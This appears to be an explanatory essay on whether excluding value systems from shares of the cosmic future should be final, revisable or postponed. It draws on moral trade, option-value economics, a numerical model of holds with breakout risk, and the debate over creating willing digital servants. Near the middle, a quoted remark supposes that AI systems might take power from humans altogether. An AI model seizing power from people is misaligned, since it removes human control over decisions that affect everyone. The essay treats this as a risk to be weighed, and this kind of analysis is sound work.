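# Making the exclusion of values revisable, or postponing it until after long moral reflection

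## What it means to shut a value system out, and for how long

An exclusion judgment is a decision that a value system, or a use of resources it calls for, gets no share of the long-term future. A value system is a set of views about what is good or right that a group would use its resources to promote, such as a religion, a political creed or a theory of well-being. Its share of the future is the resources, territory or decision power that the group controls in the long run. Governments have long made smaller judgments of this kind by banning parties, outlawing rites or seizing a sect's property. Philosophers and AI researchers now consider exclusion on a larger scale because they think that people, or AI systems acting for them, may divide up resources far beyond Earth, and that nobody may be able to undo the division.

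### Dividing the future

The setting is a world after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion on the way there, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and decades of technical progress happen in a few years. Settlers or their machines could then reach other stars and eventually other galaxies. What they built there would depend on who held power when they set out and what those people valued.

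Most rivals have a reason to share resources rather than fight for all of them. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the AI research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a simple model of two great powers after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do). Each power controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a lead so large that it can take everything. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would fall back to 1. Suppose both sides value each tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth ½ log₁₀ 10,000 + ½ log₁₀ 1 = 2, the same as 100 units for certain. An agreement to split the total gives each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. The result depends on this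 attitude to risk. A side that valued every extra unit equally would gain nothing from the deal, since the gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average. Brian Tomasik had already argued in general terms, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), that groups with differing values can expect more from a compromise than from a fight in which the winner takes all.

Groups can do better still if they divide resources according to what each values, and not just by amount. *Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), describes exchanges that are possible because the parties hold different moral views, so that each thinks the deal makes the world better. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul thinks that animals do not matter morally but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Without either changing the other's mind, they agree that she will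 donate 1 percent of her income to the poor if he gives up meat.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a moral trade that divides up all the galaxies anyone can reach. In their example, most people hold fairly common-sense ethical views, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians fill all the other reachable galaxies with whatever their theory recommends. Each group gets a future it considers very close to the best, because one galaxy is nearly enough for the majority and the utilitarians give up only one among a great many. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to help people find such deals and make the contracts iron-clad.

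Even among people of goodwill, the method works badly when both parties could always use more resources and want them for something very specific. For example, two groups that each want to fill the sky with worship of a different god have little to offer each other.

### Why anyone would be refused

The galaxy bargain works because neither party minds what the other does with its territory. But people with many other moral views would mind. Someone who thinks torture is wrong, for example, thinks it is wrong in every galaxy. Ord acknowledges that a moral trade can please both parties and still make the world worse according to people outside it. He thinks such losses would be very unlikely to outweigh the gains if people of all views took part, but this is a claim about the total and doesn't guarantee that any one deal would be a net gain.

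Abhorring a group's values is not enough reason to exclude them, since people can also pay to prevent what they abhor. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, for instance, that a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could improve it considerably by bargaining with an indifferent majority, provided the improvement was cheap. Outsiders might still prefer to forbid the abhorrent thing for two reasons. The group may want it so badly that nobody can pay them enough to give it up. Payment also rewards anyone able to make the world worse. Ord gives the example of a man who thinks animals worthless and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord expects the damage to limit itself, because people would stop making offers where offers plainly did harm.

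Threats resemble the meat-eater's case, except that the harm is deliberate. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice commits herself to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* shows that even a few carried-out threats could spoil a future. Suppose people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future keeps 98 percent of its possible value (0.99 − 0.01). If bads weigh a hundred times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1.00, and the future is worse than nothing. Even threats that nobody carries out can do damage, since people with good values may be less willing to make them and may lose most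 of their resources to people who are more willing.

This makes threats the most urgent ground for exclusion and also the hardest to handle, because a threat is not a value system, and people with any values can make one. A group that values cruelty and a group that pretends to in order to collect payment make the same offer to outsiders, so a judge who wants to exclude only the second must examine motives. Existing law forbids blackmail and recognises duress, but the line it draws does not rule out every threat like Alice's, which suggests to Moorhouse and MacAskill that an objective line may be very hard to find. They still recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. They also acknowledge that they have not studied the subject deeply, on which few people publish, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

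A majority can err in the opposite direction by forbidding things merely because it does not care for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most rich countries criminalize their distribution, although a minority of people value them highly and they arguably do little harm to society. Similar prohibitions on a cosmic scale could prevent most of what a minority view considers valuable.

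### The willing servants

In one difficult case, a bargaining group would use its share to create minds designed to serve and to enjoy serving. These servants would be happy and as intelligent as humans, and they would do nothing immoral and threaten nobody. Most of the other groups find the plan abhorrent and regard it as slavery in which the slaves are designed not to protest.

In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), Steve Petersen reported that the few who had written on the subject agreed such servitude would be a new form of slavery, and he set out to show that they were mistaken. In his fuller defence, *Designing People to Serve* (2011), he imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that builds people to order, including one who takes deep pleasure in clean, folded laundry. He observes that everyone starts life with desires they did not choose. If natural selection one day produced people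 who loved helping others above all else, nobody would call them unfree. The machine could make an exact molecular copy of one of them, and it would be odd if the copy were less free than the original. It is also hard to say whom the maker has wronged. The launderer cannot complain that she might have been a sculptor, because the sculptor would have been somebody else. Petersen does accept that if the servants reasoned their way out of their love of laundry, making them continue would be wrong.

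Adam Bales replies to this case in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024). He grants that the servants are joyful, free to leave, and willing from the first moment of their existence, but argues that their makers still impair their autonomy, for two reasons. First, all of a servant's desires derive from someone else's. For example, it wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room. Second, the makers show disrespect by directing another agent's whole will toward their own wishes. Bales denies that a wrong must leave anyone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may do her no harm and still act wrongly. A couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery act wrongly even if the child would prefer that life to none. Bales concludes that there are strong reasons against creating such servants, but he does not argue for an absolute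 ban.

In *Against Safety and Alignment*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) discusses Klara, a child's devoted artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. He grants that from a certain perspective her devotion is beautiful and that nobody is unhappier because she exists, but he does not accept her as a model for AI. In the earlier *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, he and Mara Garza proposed that makers should leave such minds free to explore values other than those the makers might impose.

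Much of the dispute is over how much the feeling of abhorrence counts as evidence. Petersen admits that he cannot always shake the sense that something here is "fishy". He gives it little weight because gut reactions have a poor record, above all towards people who differ in skin colour, religion or sexual orientation. Bales answers that considered judgments are more than gut reactions, and that instinctive sympathy drove many of the moral reforms people now admire. Both are right about the history, so it does not settle the dispute. Judges who felt certain about the servants today would be claiming knowledge that careful people on each side lack.

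They could err by shutting out a value system that deserved a share (wrongful exclusion) or by giving a share to one that did not (wrongful inclusion). Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people could design digital minds never to complain about a servitude that might nonetheless be bad, and that people who do not exist cannot complain of their nonexistence. The servants would therefore say they were delighted if their makers were wrongly given a galaxy, and would not exist to object if their makers were wrongly refused one.

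### Four things to exclude

"Excluding" the servant-makers could mean several different things, and the costs differ widely.

| What the judgment excludes | What it forbids | What the servant-makers keep |
|---|---|---|
| An act | One kind of conduct, for everybody, such as threatening to create suffering minds unless others pay | Their galaxy, their servants and their say |
| A use of resources | Spending any share on creating willing servants | Their galaxy, for any other purpose |
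| A share | Controlling resources in the name of this value system | The right to argue that the decision was a mistake |
| A voice | Taking part in the discussion that sets shares and rules | Whatever resources others leave them, with no means of defending them |

These kinds of exclusion can overlap. A ban on a use applies to everyone on paper but may burden only one group in practice, as with the drug laws. It can also amount to taking away a group's whole share. If the servant-makers care only about servants, a galaxy in which they may not create any is worthless to them, whereas a group with a dozen other projects would hardly notice the rule. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that for some views a small fraction of all resources would be enough for a near-best future, so giving those views nothing causes a great loss by their standards and saves very little. Excluding a voice differs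 in kind from the other exclusions because it removes the people most likely to show that an earlier judgment was wrong.

### For good, for now, or on hold

Suppose the bargain would have given the servant-makers one galaxy in every hundred. Under final exclusion, the other groups divide that share among themselves and never reopen the matter. Under revisable exclusion, they also refuse the servant-makers the share and may use it themselves, but they commit to a procedure by which new arguments or evidence can overturn the refusal. Under postponement, nobody settles those galaxies until a later decision.

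Putting a value system on hold preserves what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with more knowledge. But the galaxy stays unsettled in the meantime, and there is a risk of breakout, where the excluded group gains resources or power before the decision is made. Humanity might make that decision through a long reflection, a proposed safe period for working out what is of value before doing anything irreversible.

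Judges can choose different policies for different things. They could ban threats permanently, postpone the creation of servants, and let the servant-makers keep their voice.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives a general argument against finality. He thinks people today have almost no idea what the best possible futures look like, and that committing now to a particular vision would be a great mistake. He would instead aim for what he calls viatopia, a state of the world from which society can steer itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those prove to be. Many moral outlooks would flourish in it and many futures would stay open. A defender of final exclusion can answer that recognising something intolerable takes much less knowledge than recognising the ideal. This answer is persuasive for torture but much weaker for joyful servants, since Petersen and Bales dispute whether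 that case is intolerable.

Calling a judgment provisional does not guarantee that anyone can reverse it. If other groups have meanwhile filled the galaxy with their own people, nobody can give it to the servant-makers without displacing the inhabitants. Forethought also suggests that great powers might use AI systems to enforce their agreements, holding each party to the terms even against its own interests. Such a system would enforce a mistaken exclusion as reliably as a fair division. An excluded group also has little to bargain with, since the result of any negotiation depends on what each side controls and on what happens if talks fail. Each of these obstacles can lead to lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change some feature of their society. As a modest safeguard, Forethought mentions giving agreements an expiry date or limiting them to certain kinds of resources.

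Inclusion can be just as hard to take back. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) warns that any justification for willing servitude is fragile, because the treatment could become wrong if the servants reflected and came to reject it, or if their makers denied them the chance to reflect. By then the servants would exist, perhaps by the billions, and most might still want only to serve. Petersen considers a small version of this problem. He writes that if people stopped wearing clothes and the laundry ran out, we would owe the servants who want to do laundry some unnecessarily dirty clothes.

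## The value of waiting before deciding

The judges may be unable to take back a galaxy once they have given it away, whether to the servant-makers or to other settlers. Economists studied the same problem in decisions about whether to build on wild land, and worked out what waiting is worth.

### From wild land to widget factories

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis handles an uncertain future by comparing averages. A government deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam estimates the average worth of the dam and of the untouched valley, then picks the larger figure. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this method undervalues the valley. The government can still build later if people turn out not to care about the valley, but it cannot restore the valley if it builds and people later come to treasure wild ones. As long as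 the government expects to learn more, leaving the valley alone has an extra value on top of its average worth, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the same idea, and in a companion paper he called the resulting tilt toward delay the irreversibility effect. Even a government with no dislike of risk should count this extra value.

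Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve credit Arrow, Fisher and Henry with pioneering the study of irreversible investment. A business example shows most easily how large the extra value of waiting can be. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) imagines a firm that can build a widget factory for $800, which it cannot get back. The factory will make one widget a year for ever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $300. Under the rule that business schools teach, the firm should build.

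Now suppose the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen. Half the time it builds nothing and loses nothing. Otherwise it pays $800 for a factory whose sales are then worth $1,650, a profit of $850. Half of $850, discounted by a year, is $386. Waiting is worth $86 more than building at once, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

Pindyck and Avinash Dixit later built a general theory of investment on this reasoning in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Their option value is the value of waiting minus the value of acting now. It is $86 in the example, and it can be negative. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build today, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the protection against a fall in price. Arrow and Fisher instead measured how much the chance to learn adds to the value of leaving the valley alone. That amount can be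 positive even when building at once is the better choice. So the judges of a value system need to know whether waiting is better than the best thing they could do today, not just whether it has some value.

The case for delay is strongest when the choice is all or nothing, and less general when people can build a little now and more later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another. A generation in desperate need would be in that position, though it is very unlikely to need a distant galaxy urgently.

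### When waiting pays

Waiting is valuable only if people cannot undo the choice, will learn more in the meantime, and can act on what they learn.

In the case of the valley, only one choice is irreversible, and leaving the land alone keeps every option open. Judges of a value system may have no such safe default. Including a group has effects that nobody can undo, and so does excluding it if the other groups fill the galaxy with their own people. A hold therefore has to be a separate third choice. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this century might lock in values, institutions and distributions of resources, which would make many such choices irreversible at about the same time. Where an exclusion is easy to reverse, however, a hold is wasteful. If the share consists of money, for example, the judges can let others use it, keep thinking, and pay the excluded group later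 if they change their minds.

A widget firm can learn next year's price just by waiting, but learning whether willing servitude is wrong takes inquiry. Postponing the decision without any inquiry therefore has the drawbacks of delay and none of the benefits.

The third condition, that new information can still change what is done, is the easiest to forget. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) illustrates it with Jonny, who sells ice cream and can rent a stall on the beach for $10. He will make $50 if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains, which he thinks equally likely. The stall earns him $15 on average, so he would rent it without a forecast. A perfect forecast would save him the $10 on a rainy day, so it is worth $5 to him. But if Jonny is so lazy that he will not rent the stall whatever he hears, the forecast is worth nothing. Information is likewise worth nothing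 to judges who have lost the power to carry out their decision. Pindyck's firm can also lose the chance to wait. If a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one factory, the firm must build now or not at all, and it can no longer choose the plan of waiting, worth $386.

### What moral knowledge is worth

Economists had applied this arithmetic to facts such as prices and the weather, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply it to morality. They define moral information as anything, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition, that ought to change how strongly a person believes a fundamental moral claim. Its value is the expected value of the decision a person would make with it, minus the expected value of the decision she would make without it.

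The main example is a foundation with $10 million to give away. It can buy malaria nets, which provide one year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. Or it can fund campaigns that move hens out of cages, at 3,800 hens for every $100. The foundation's leader is 99 percent sure that cages do not matter morally. She gives a 1 percent chance to the view that freeing one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On that view the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million years. Multiplied by her 1 percent chance, this is 38,000 years, fewer than the nets provide, so she should choose the nets.

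Suppose she could first learn the truth about hens for certain. There is a 99% chance that she would buy the nets anyway and gain nothing from the knowledge, and a 1% chance that she would switch and do extra good worth 3.7 million healthy years. The knowledge is therefore worth 37,000 healthy years on average, and she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it.

Because no one can be certain in ethics, MacAskill and colleagues repeat the calculation for unreliable sources. If the leader trusts the majority of philosophers to be right 90 percent of the time, consulting them is worth about 23,000 years. At 75 percent it is worth about 3,000 years, and at 70 percent it is worth nothing, because even a verdict in favour of the hens would leave her thinking the nets were the better choice.

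It can be worth spending time, as well as money, to resolve moral uncertainty. In another of their examples, Sophie is choosing between a legal career that would support her family and charity work that would save a hundred strangers. She is 95 percent sure that her family counts a hundred times as much as strangers do. If studying ethics could settle the question for certain, she should be willing to spend up to sixteen of her forty working years on it. They don't advise her to study for that long, since a few years might teach her most of what she needs. The same caution applies to delaying a decision about how to use a galaxy. The stakes can justify a very long wait, but it should end when further study stops changing people's minds.

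MacAskill and colleagues chose the credences in these examples to show that the value of moral information can be high, not that it usually is. They still think society spends too little on it, and guess that the world spends less than 0.05 percent of its income on directly asking what people ought to do.

### A hold in numbers

The same method gives a rough answer for exclusion. Suppose judges think a value system has a one in ten chance of being acceptable (p = 0.1). Giving it a share would do 100 units of good if it is acceptable (G) and 100 units of harm if it is abhorrent (L). Excluding it is the baseline, with a score of 0. Including it at once scores 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80, so judges with only these two choices should exclude it.

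Now let them put it on hold. The wait costs 1 unit (c), which covers the inquiry and whatever good others might have done with the share in the meantime. The inquiry approves an acceptable view 60 percent of the time (r) and, to begin with, never approves an abhorrent one. There is also a probability h of breakout over the whole period of the wait, in which case the group takes its share whatever its merits. The score is then

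Hold = (1 − h)rpG + h[pG − (1 − p)L] − c = 6(1 − h) − 80h − 1 = 5 − 86h.

With no risk of breakout, holding beats exclusion by 5 units. Each percentage point of risk reduces this advantage by 0.86 units, so it disappears at about 5.8 percent. Over a hundred-year hold, that allows a yearly risk of only about one in 1,700.

Changing the inputs shows which of them matter. Making the wait free would raise the threshold only from 5.8 to 7 percent. If an abhorrent view would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 0.6 percent. The judges' initial opinion of the view makes the largest difference:

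| Chance that the view is acceptable | Score for including it at once | Score for holding, with no breakout | Breakout risk at which holding stops beating exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −98 | −0.4 | None is low enough |
| 5% | −90 | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | −80 | 5 | 5.8% |
| 30% | −40 | 17 | 29% |
| 50% | 0 | 29 | 97% |

A view with a one in a hundred chance of being right is not worth keeping open even when doing so is perfectly safe, because the likely findings don't justify the effort of inquiry. A view that evenly divides careful people is worth keeping open at almost any risk. For anyone who finds both Petersen and Bales persuasive, the case of the joyful servants is close to evenly balanced, so it belongs near the bottom of the table. A creed that endorses torture belongs at the top, with the views least likely to be right.

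### When the inquiry makes mistakes

The example has so far assumed that the inquiry never approves an abhorrent view. Now assume that it approves 5 percent of them. Out of 1,000 value systems like the one in the example, 100 are acceptable and 900 are abhorrent. The inquiry approves 60 of the acceptable ones and 45 of the abhorrent ones, so three approvals in seven are wrong. Even with no risk of breakout, the gain from holding falls from 5 units to 0.5 (6 − 4.5 − 1), and a breakout risk of 0.6 percent eliminates it. If the inquiry approves more than 5.6 percent of abhorrent views, exclusion is better even without that risk.

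An inquiry that judges both acceptable and abhorrent views correctly 90 percent of the time would be useless here. It would approve 90 acceptable views and 90 abhorrent ones, and because a share for an abhorrent view does as much harm as a share for an acceptable one does good, the effects would cancel out. Equally reliable advice was very valuable to the foundation's leader, because a correct change of mind about hens would do 38 times as much good as the nets, while a mistaken one would waste only the price of the nets.

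This is a reason to set a demanding standard for approval. Because abhorrent views outnumber acceptable ones nine to one in the example, lowering the approval rate for abhorrent views by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the rate for acceptable views by nine. A strict inquiry that approved only 40 percent of acceptable views but just 1 percent of abhorrent ones would make holding worth 2.1 units, four times as much as the laxer inquiry would. It would also leave more acceptable views excluded.

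Nobody knows how often philosophical argument leads people to condemn what is permissible or to permit what is wrong, and MacAskill and colleagues leave open which error is more common. They suggest estimating the chance of a change of mind by looking at how often past study has changed one's view and how much difference the change made. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that such changes may show overconfidence rather than learning. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people often react too strongly to a new moral argument, but reply that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

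### The option in the wrong hands

The calculations above assume that the people who decide later will at least try to decide well. This assumption is most disputed in debates about human extinction. Some writers argue that preventing extinction makes sense even for people who doubt that humanity's future will be good, because extinction is permanent, whereas survivors could still choose not to settle space if they concluded that it would do more harm than good.

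Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, thinks this gives option value far too much weight, at least on moral views that put preventing bad outcomes first. He argues that descendants wise enough to reflect at length, and unselfish enough to give up settling space because of what they concluded, would already have averted most of the bad futures. The option would therefore lead to the right conduct "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". He expects most future suffering to come from worlds in which events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, makes the same case.

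In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz favour preventing extinction, but they accept that waiting would help only if future people had better values or judgment than ours, or were more willing to act on moral reasons. Future people would also have to coordinate well enough to stop every group from settling space, possibly against strong economic incentives. Small improvements in each of these areas would not be enough.

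Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the value of waiting with four equally likely cases. The future belongs to either good or indifferent people, and the correct moral view either gives priority to preventing harm or balances harm against good. If preventing harm comes first, space settlement scores −100 under indifferent people and −10 under good ones. On the balanced view, it scores −5 under indifferent people and +100 under good ones. Good people who learned that preventing harm came first would not settle space, which would change the −10 to 0. Indifferent people would settle anyway, so the −100 would remain. The option to decide later therefore raises the average score from −3.75 to −1.25. In a fuller model, in which the value of the future most likely lay between −0.9 and 0.9, they put the value of this option at 0.07.

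*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects these arguments and adds a question: why would a future be so terrible if the people in it could stop it by reflecting and coordinating? It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who points out that settlers who leave before a thorough moral discussion may end up too far apart to coordinate, and that AI systems might take power from humans altogether.

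The objection also applies to exclusion, because a hold leaves the decision to later people too. How much it matters depends on what badly motivated successors would do with the share. They might approve whatever view was on hold, perhaps because they had come to agree with it. The model scores this as −80, the same as a breakout, so the 5.8 percent would have to cover both dangers together. Or they might refuse everybody and keep the share. The group on hold would then get nothing, as under exclusion, and the world would lose only what the delay itself takes away. If successors would be selfish in this way, holding scores better than exclusion as long as the chance that they take over is below 83 percent.

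Exclusion is also less final than extinction, because bad successors can overrule an exclusion judgment unless someone enforces it against them. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the excluded group will get its share anyway. Exclusion then scores −4 instead of 0, and holding is better as long as the breakout risk is below about 10.5 percent. The judges should therefore count only the extra risk that a hold creates. That extra risk depends on how breakouts happen and on whether a hold makes them more likely by leaving valuable resources unguarded. Judges could avoid the problem by having AI systems enforce the exclusion forever, but that would make any mistake permanent.

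A reader of *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* complained that its title claimed too much, because the argument is about extinction, not keeping options open in general. Gloor's concessions support the complaint. He agrees that later generations will know more, that new considerations could overturn present thinking about the worst risks, and that some of those risks would remain even after long reflection. He still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly.

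Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the option to decide later is worth most when people are unsure which moral view is right, not when they doubt that their successors will be altruistic. Judges would therefore have good reason to postpone a decision about the servants. Petersen and Bales largely agree about what the servants would feel but disagree about whether making them is wrong, and more moral inquiry could help settle that. Waiting would do little for anyone facing a threat, because the difficulty there is telling a cruel group from one that is bluffing for payment, which even centuries of philosophy would not make easier.

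Another commenter on the same essay observed that the argument works best when the person keeping an option open is the one who will use it, and that humanity is a very different agent. The commenter imagined machines that want to turn the universe into paperclips and pause for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. The servant-makers might feel the same about an inquiry staffed entirely by people who find them abhorrent. In the model, their doubts would mean a lower r. If the inquiry would approve an acceptable view only one time in ten, the expected gain would just equal the loss from waiting, and the hold would be worth no more than exclusion.

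## What can go wrong while the decision waits

The model of a hold used a single probability for every way a value system might get its share before the judges decide. Few of those ways look like an attack. A group can claim resources that nobody owns yet, or gain influence over the people who will decide. It can also multiply the number of minds that share its values, or become so entrenched that nobody is willing to do what it would take to remove it.

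MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains why such gains might last much longer than they used to. Past rulers lost power because they died, because their children grew up with other ideas, and because inventions, disasters and foreign rivals upset their plans. Advanced AI could weaken all of these forces. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot.

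Lock-in can also happen before change becomes impossible. MacAskill borrows a broader definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. By this definition, a breakout may go unnoticed, because the servant-makers would have won once their eventual success became nearly certain, perhaps long before they controlled any galaxies.

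### Taking what nobody owns

While the decision waits, one group can pull ahead by growing faster than everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI and robots do all the work, so a country can turn its output into more workers and grow faster the larger it becomes. The essay uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they reach 4 and 1.33 when kt is 0.25, so the larger country's lead grows from two to one to three to one. The lead is six to one when kt is 0.4 and fifty-one to one when it is 0.49.

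The formula assumes that countries neither trade nor learn from each other. With trade, a leader needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. Copying is a more serious obstacle, because the leader has to discover each new technology, while its rivals can learn it by taking products apart or hiring people who understand it. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

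Space changes this, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country's technical lead has given it 90 percent of world output. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, other countries catch up and its share falls. But if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, it keeps them even after the others catch up. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, makes the same argument and adds that the leader could come to dominate the others without any military action. A value system can benefit in the same way if the leaders of the right country or company believe in it.

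The essay on outgrowing the world leaves open whether a leader could take a larger share of new resources than its existing share of output. A country with 60 percent of output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if the others saw what was coming. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, argues that a small head start could be enough. Its example is a Dyson swarm, a collection of solar panels orbiting the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids to make panels, which would power more mining, so growth would compound. The post estimates that a rival starting four years late would need to invest $40 billion to catch up with a leader that had started with $500 million, or about eighty times as much.

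Commenters found this too simple. One replied that no power with the technology would let a rival get a year ahead. Another doubted that anyone could do it in secret, because such a project is far beyond the abilities of today's space companies. The post's author gives only a 20 percent chance that someone could hide the work, and even then only briefly.

Beyond the solar system, breakout might take little effort. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach. Each would carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever arrives first can keep them indefinitely, so ownership would depend on who launches first. The judges would struggle to overtake these spacecraft,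 which would already be moving at close to the speed of light.

Distance also limits what they could do afterwards. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal leaving Earth today could reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, but that nothing sent further than half that distance could come back or report home. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies lie beyond that halfway point. If the servant-makers settled there, nobody on Earth would find out how they treated their servants.

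The law does little to prevent any of this. The main agreement is still the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and the biggest space powers did not join the 1979 Moon Agreement, which had stricter rules on natural resources (80,000 Hours, *Space governance*). The United States has recognised its citizens' property rights in space resources since 2015, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. But large claims are still some way off. Venn (2026), in *Moon base plans will push the lunar market further into the 2030s*, expects delays to NASA's Artemis programme to postpone large-scale activity even on the Moon.

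### Winning over the judges

A group with no galaxies can still win if it gains control of the body that allocates them. Phenomenal World (2026), a publication on political economy, describes a small present-day version, in which companies have gained growing influence over the rules for satellite licences and orbital debris during the past fifteen years. Governments once treated these rules as questions of public policy.

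MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" shows how a temporary advantage in such a body could become permanent. A government that can secure its power for ten years may use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. If its chance of losing power is 10 percent in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk, it has an 81 percent chance of still being in power after ten periods, or 10,230 years. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per decade, that chance would be practically zero.

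The guardians of a hold need surveillance and force to keep everyone away from the disputed galaxies, and both would also help them stay in office. They might sincerely think it reckless to step down. MacAskill notes that a democrat would not want to risk a later fascist takeover, and a fascist would feel the same about democracy. A hold therefore needs guardians who can stop everyone else from taking the galaxies but cannot decide alone what happens to them. If the guardians also build an AI system to enforce the rules, as great powers might do with a treaty, its original instructions may stay in force after all the guardians are gone.

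### Making more believers

Suppose instead that the judges stay honest and will put the matter to a vote. The excluded group can then add voters of its own. A group with 1 percent of the population that grows two percentage points a year faster than the rest needs about 230 years to reach half. But if its members are digital minds that it can copy, it needs fewer than seven doublings. At one doubling a year, it would have a majority within seven years, well before a hundred-year hold ended.

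MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. He points out that a dictator with such subjects would hardly need police, since the population would endorse the regime. Similarly, if the servant-makers created a billion servants who love their work, these new voters would sincerely vote for more servants.

Judges cannot disregard every convert, because a hold exists to let people change their minds. If the servant-makers persuaded half the world by argument, that would be some evidence that they were right, but the agreement of a population built to agree with them would not be. Some cases fall in between and would be hard to judge, such as children raised in a closed community or adults who alter their own minds.

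MacAskill worries that people may one day be able to choose their beliefs precisely, and that a religious zealot could then make himself permanently certain of his faith. People who want to exclude a group could likewise make their abhorrence of its views unshakeable, perhaps under pressure from their communities. If enough of the majority did this while the decision was on hold, the inquiry would continue but could no longer change the result.

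MacAskill also cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation takes over. Moral progress may work the same way. If so, a hold during which nobody dies, or during which parents design their successors' opinions, would lose much of the learning meant to justify it.

### The clause that expired in 1808

The United States once wrote a postponement of this kind into its Constitution. In 1787 an early draft would have barred Congress from ever banning the import of enslaved people from Africa. Some delegates wanted the trade to end, but those from South Carolina and Georgia threatened that their states would stay out of the union unless the trade was protected. A committee proposed protecting it until 1800, and the convention moved the date to 1808. James Madison objected that twenty years would bring "all the mischief that can be apprehended".

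The final text of the US Constitution stopped Congress from prohibiting the slave trade before 1808 and allowed a tax of at most ten dollars on each person brought in. Article V barred amendments to this clause until the same year. The states could still ban the trade themselves, and most did.

The arrangement worked on its own terms. Congress banned the import of slaves in early 1807, by 113 votes to 5 in the House, and the ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. But slavery kept growing, as the federal census and estimates of the cotton crop show.

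| Year | Enslaved population | Cotton crop (bales) |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 698,000 | 3,000 |
| 1810 | 1,191,000 | 178,000 |
| 1830 | 2,009,000 | 731,000 |
| 1860 | 3,954,000 | 3,837,000 |

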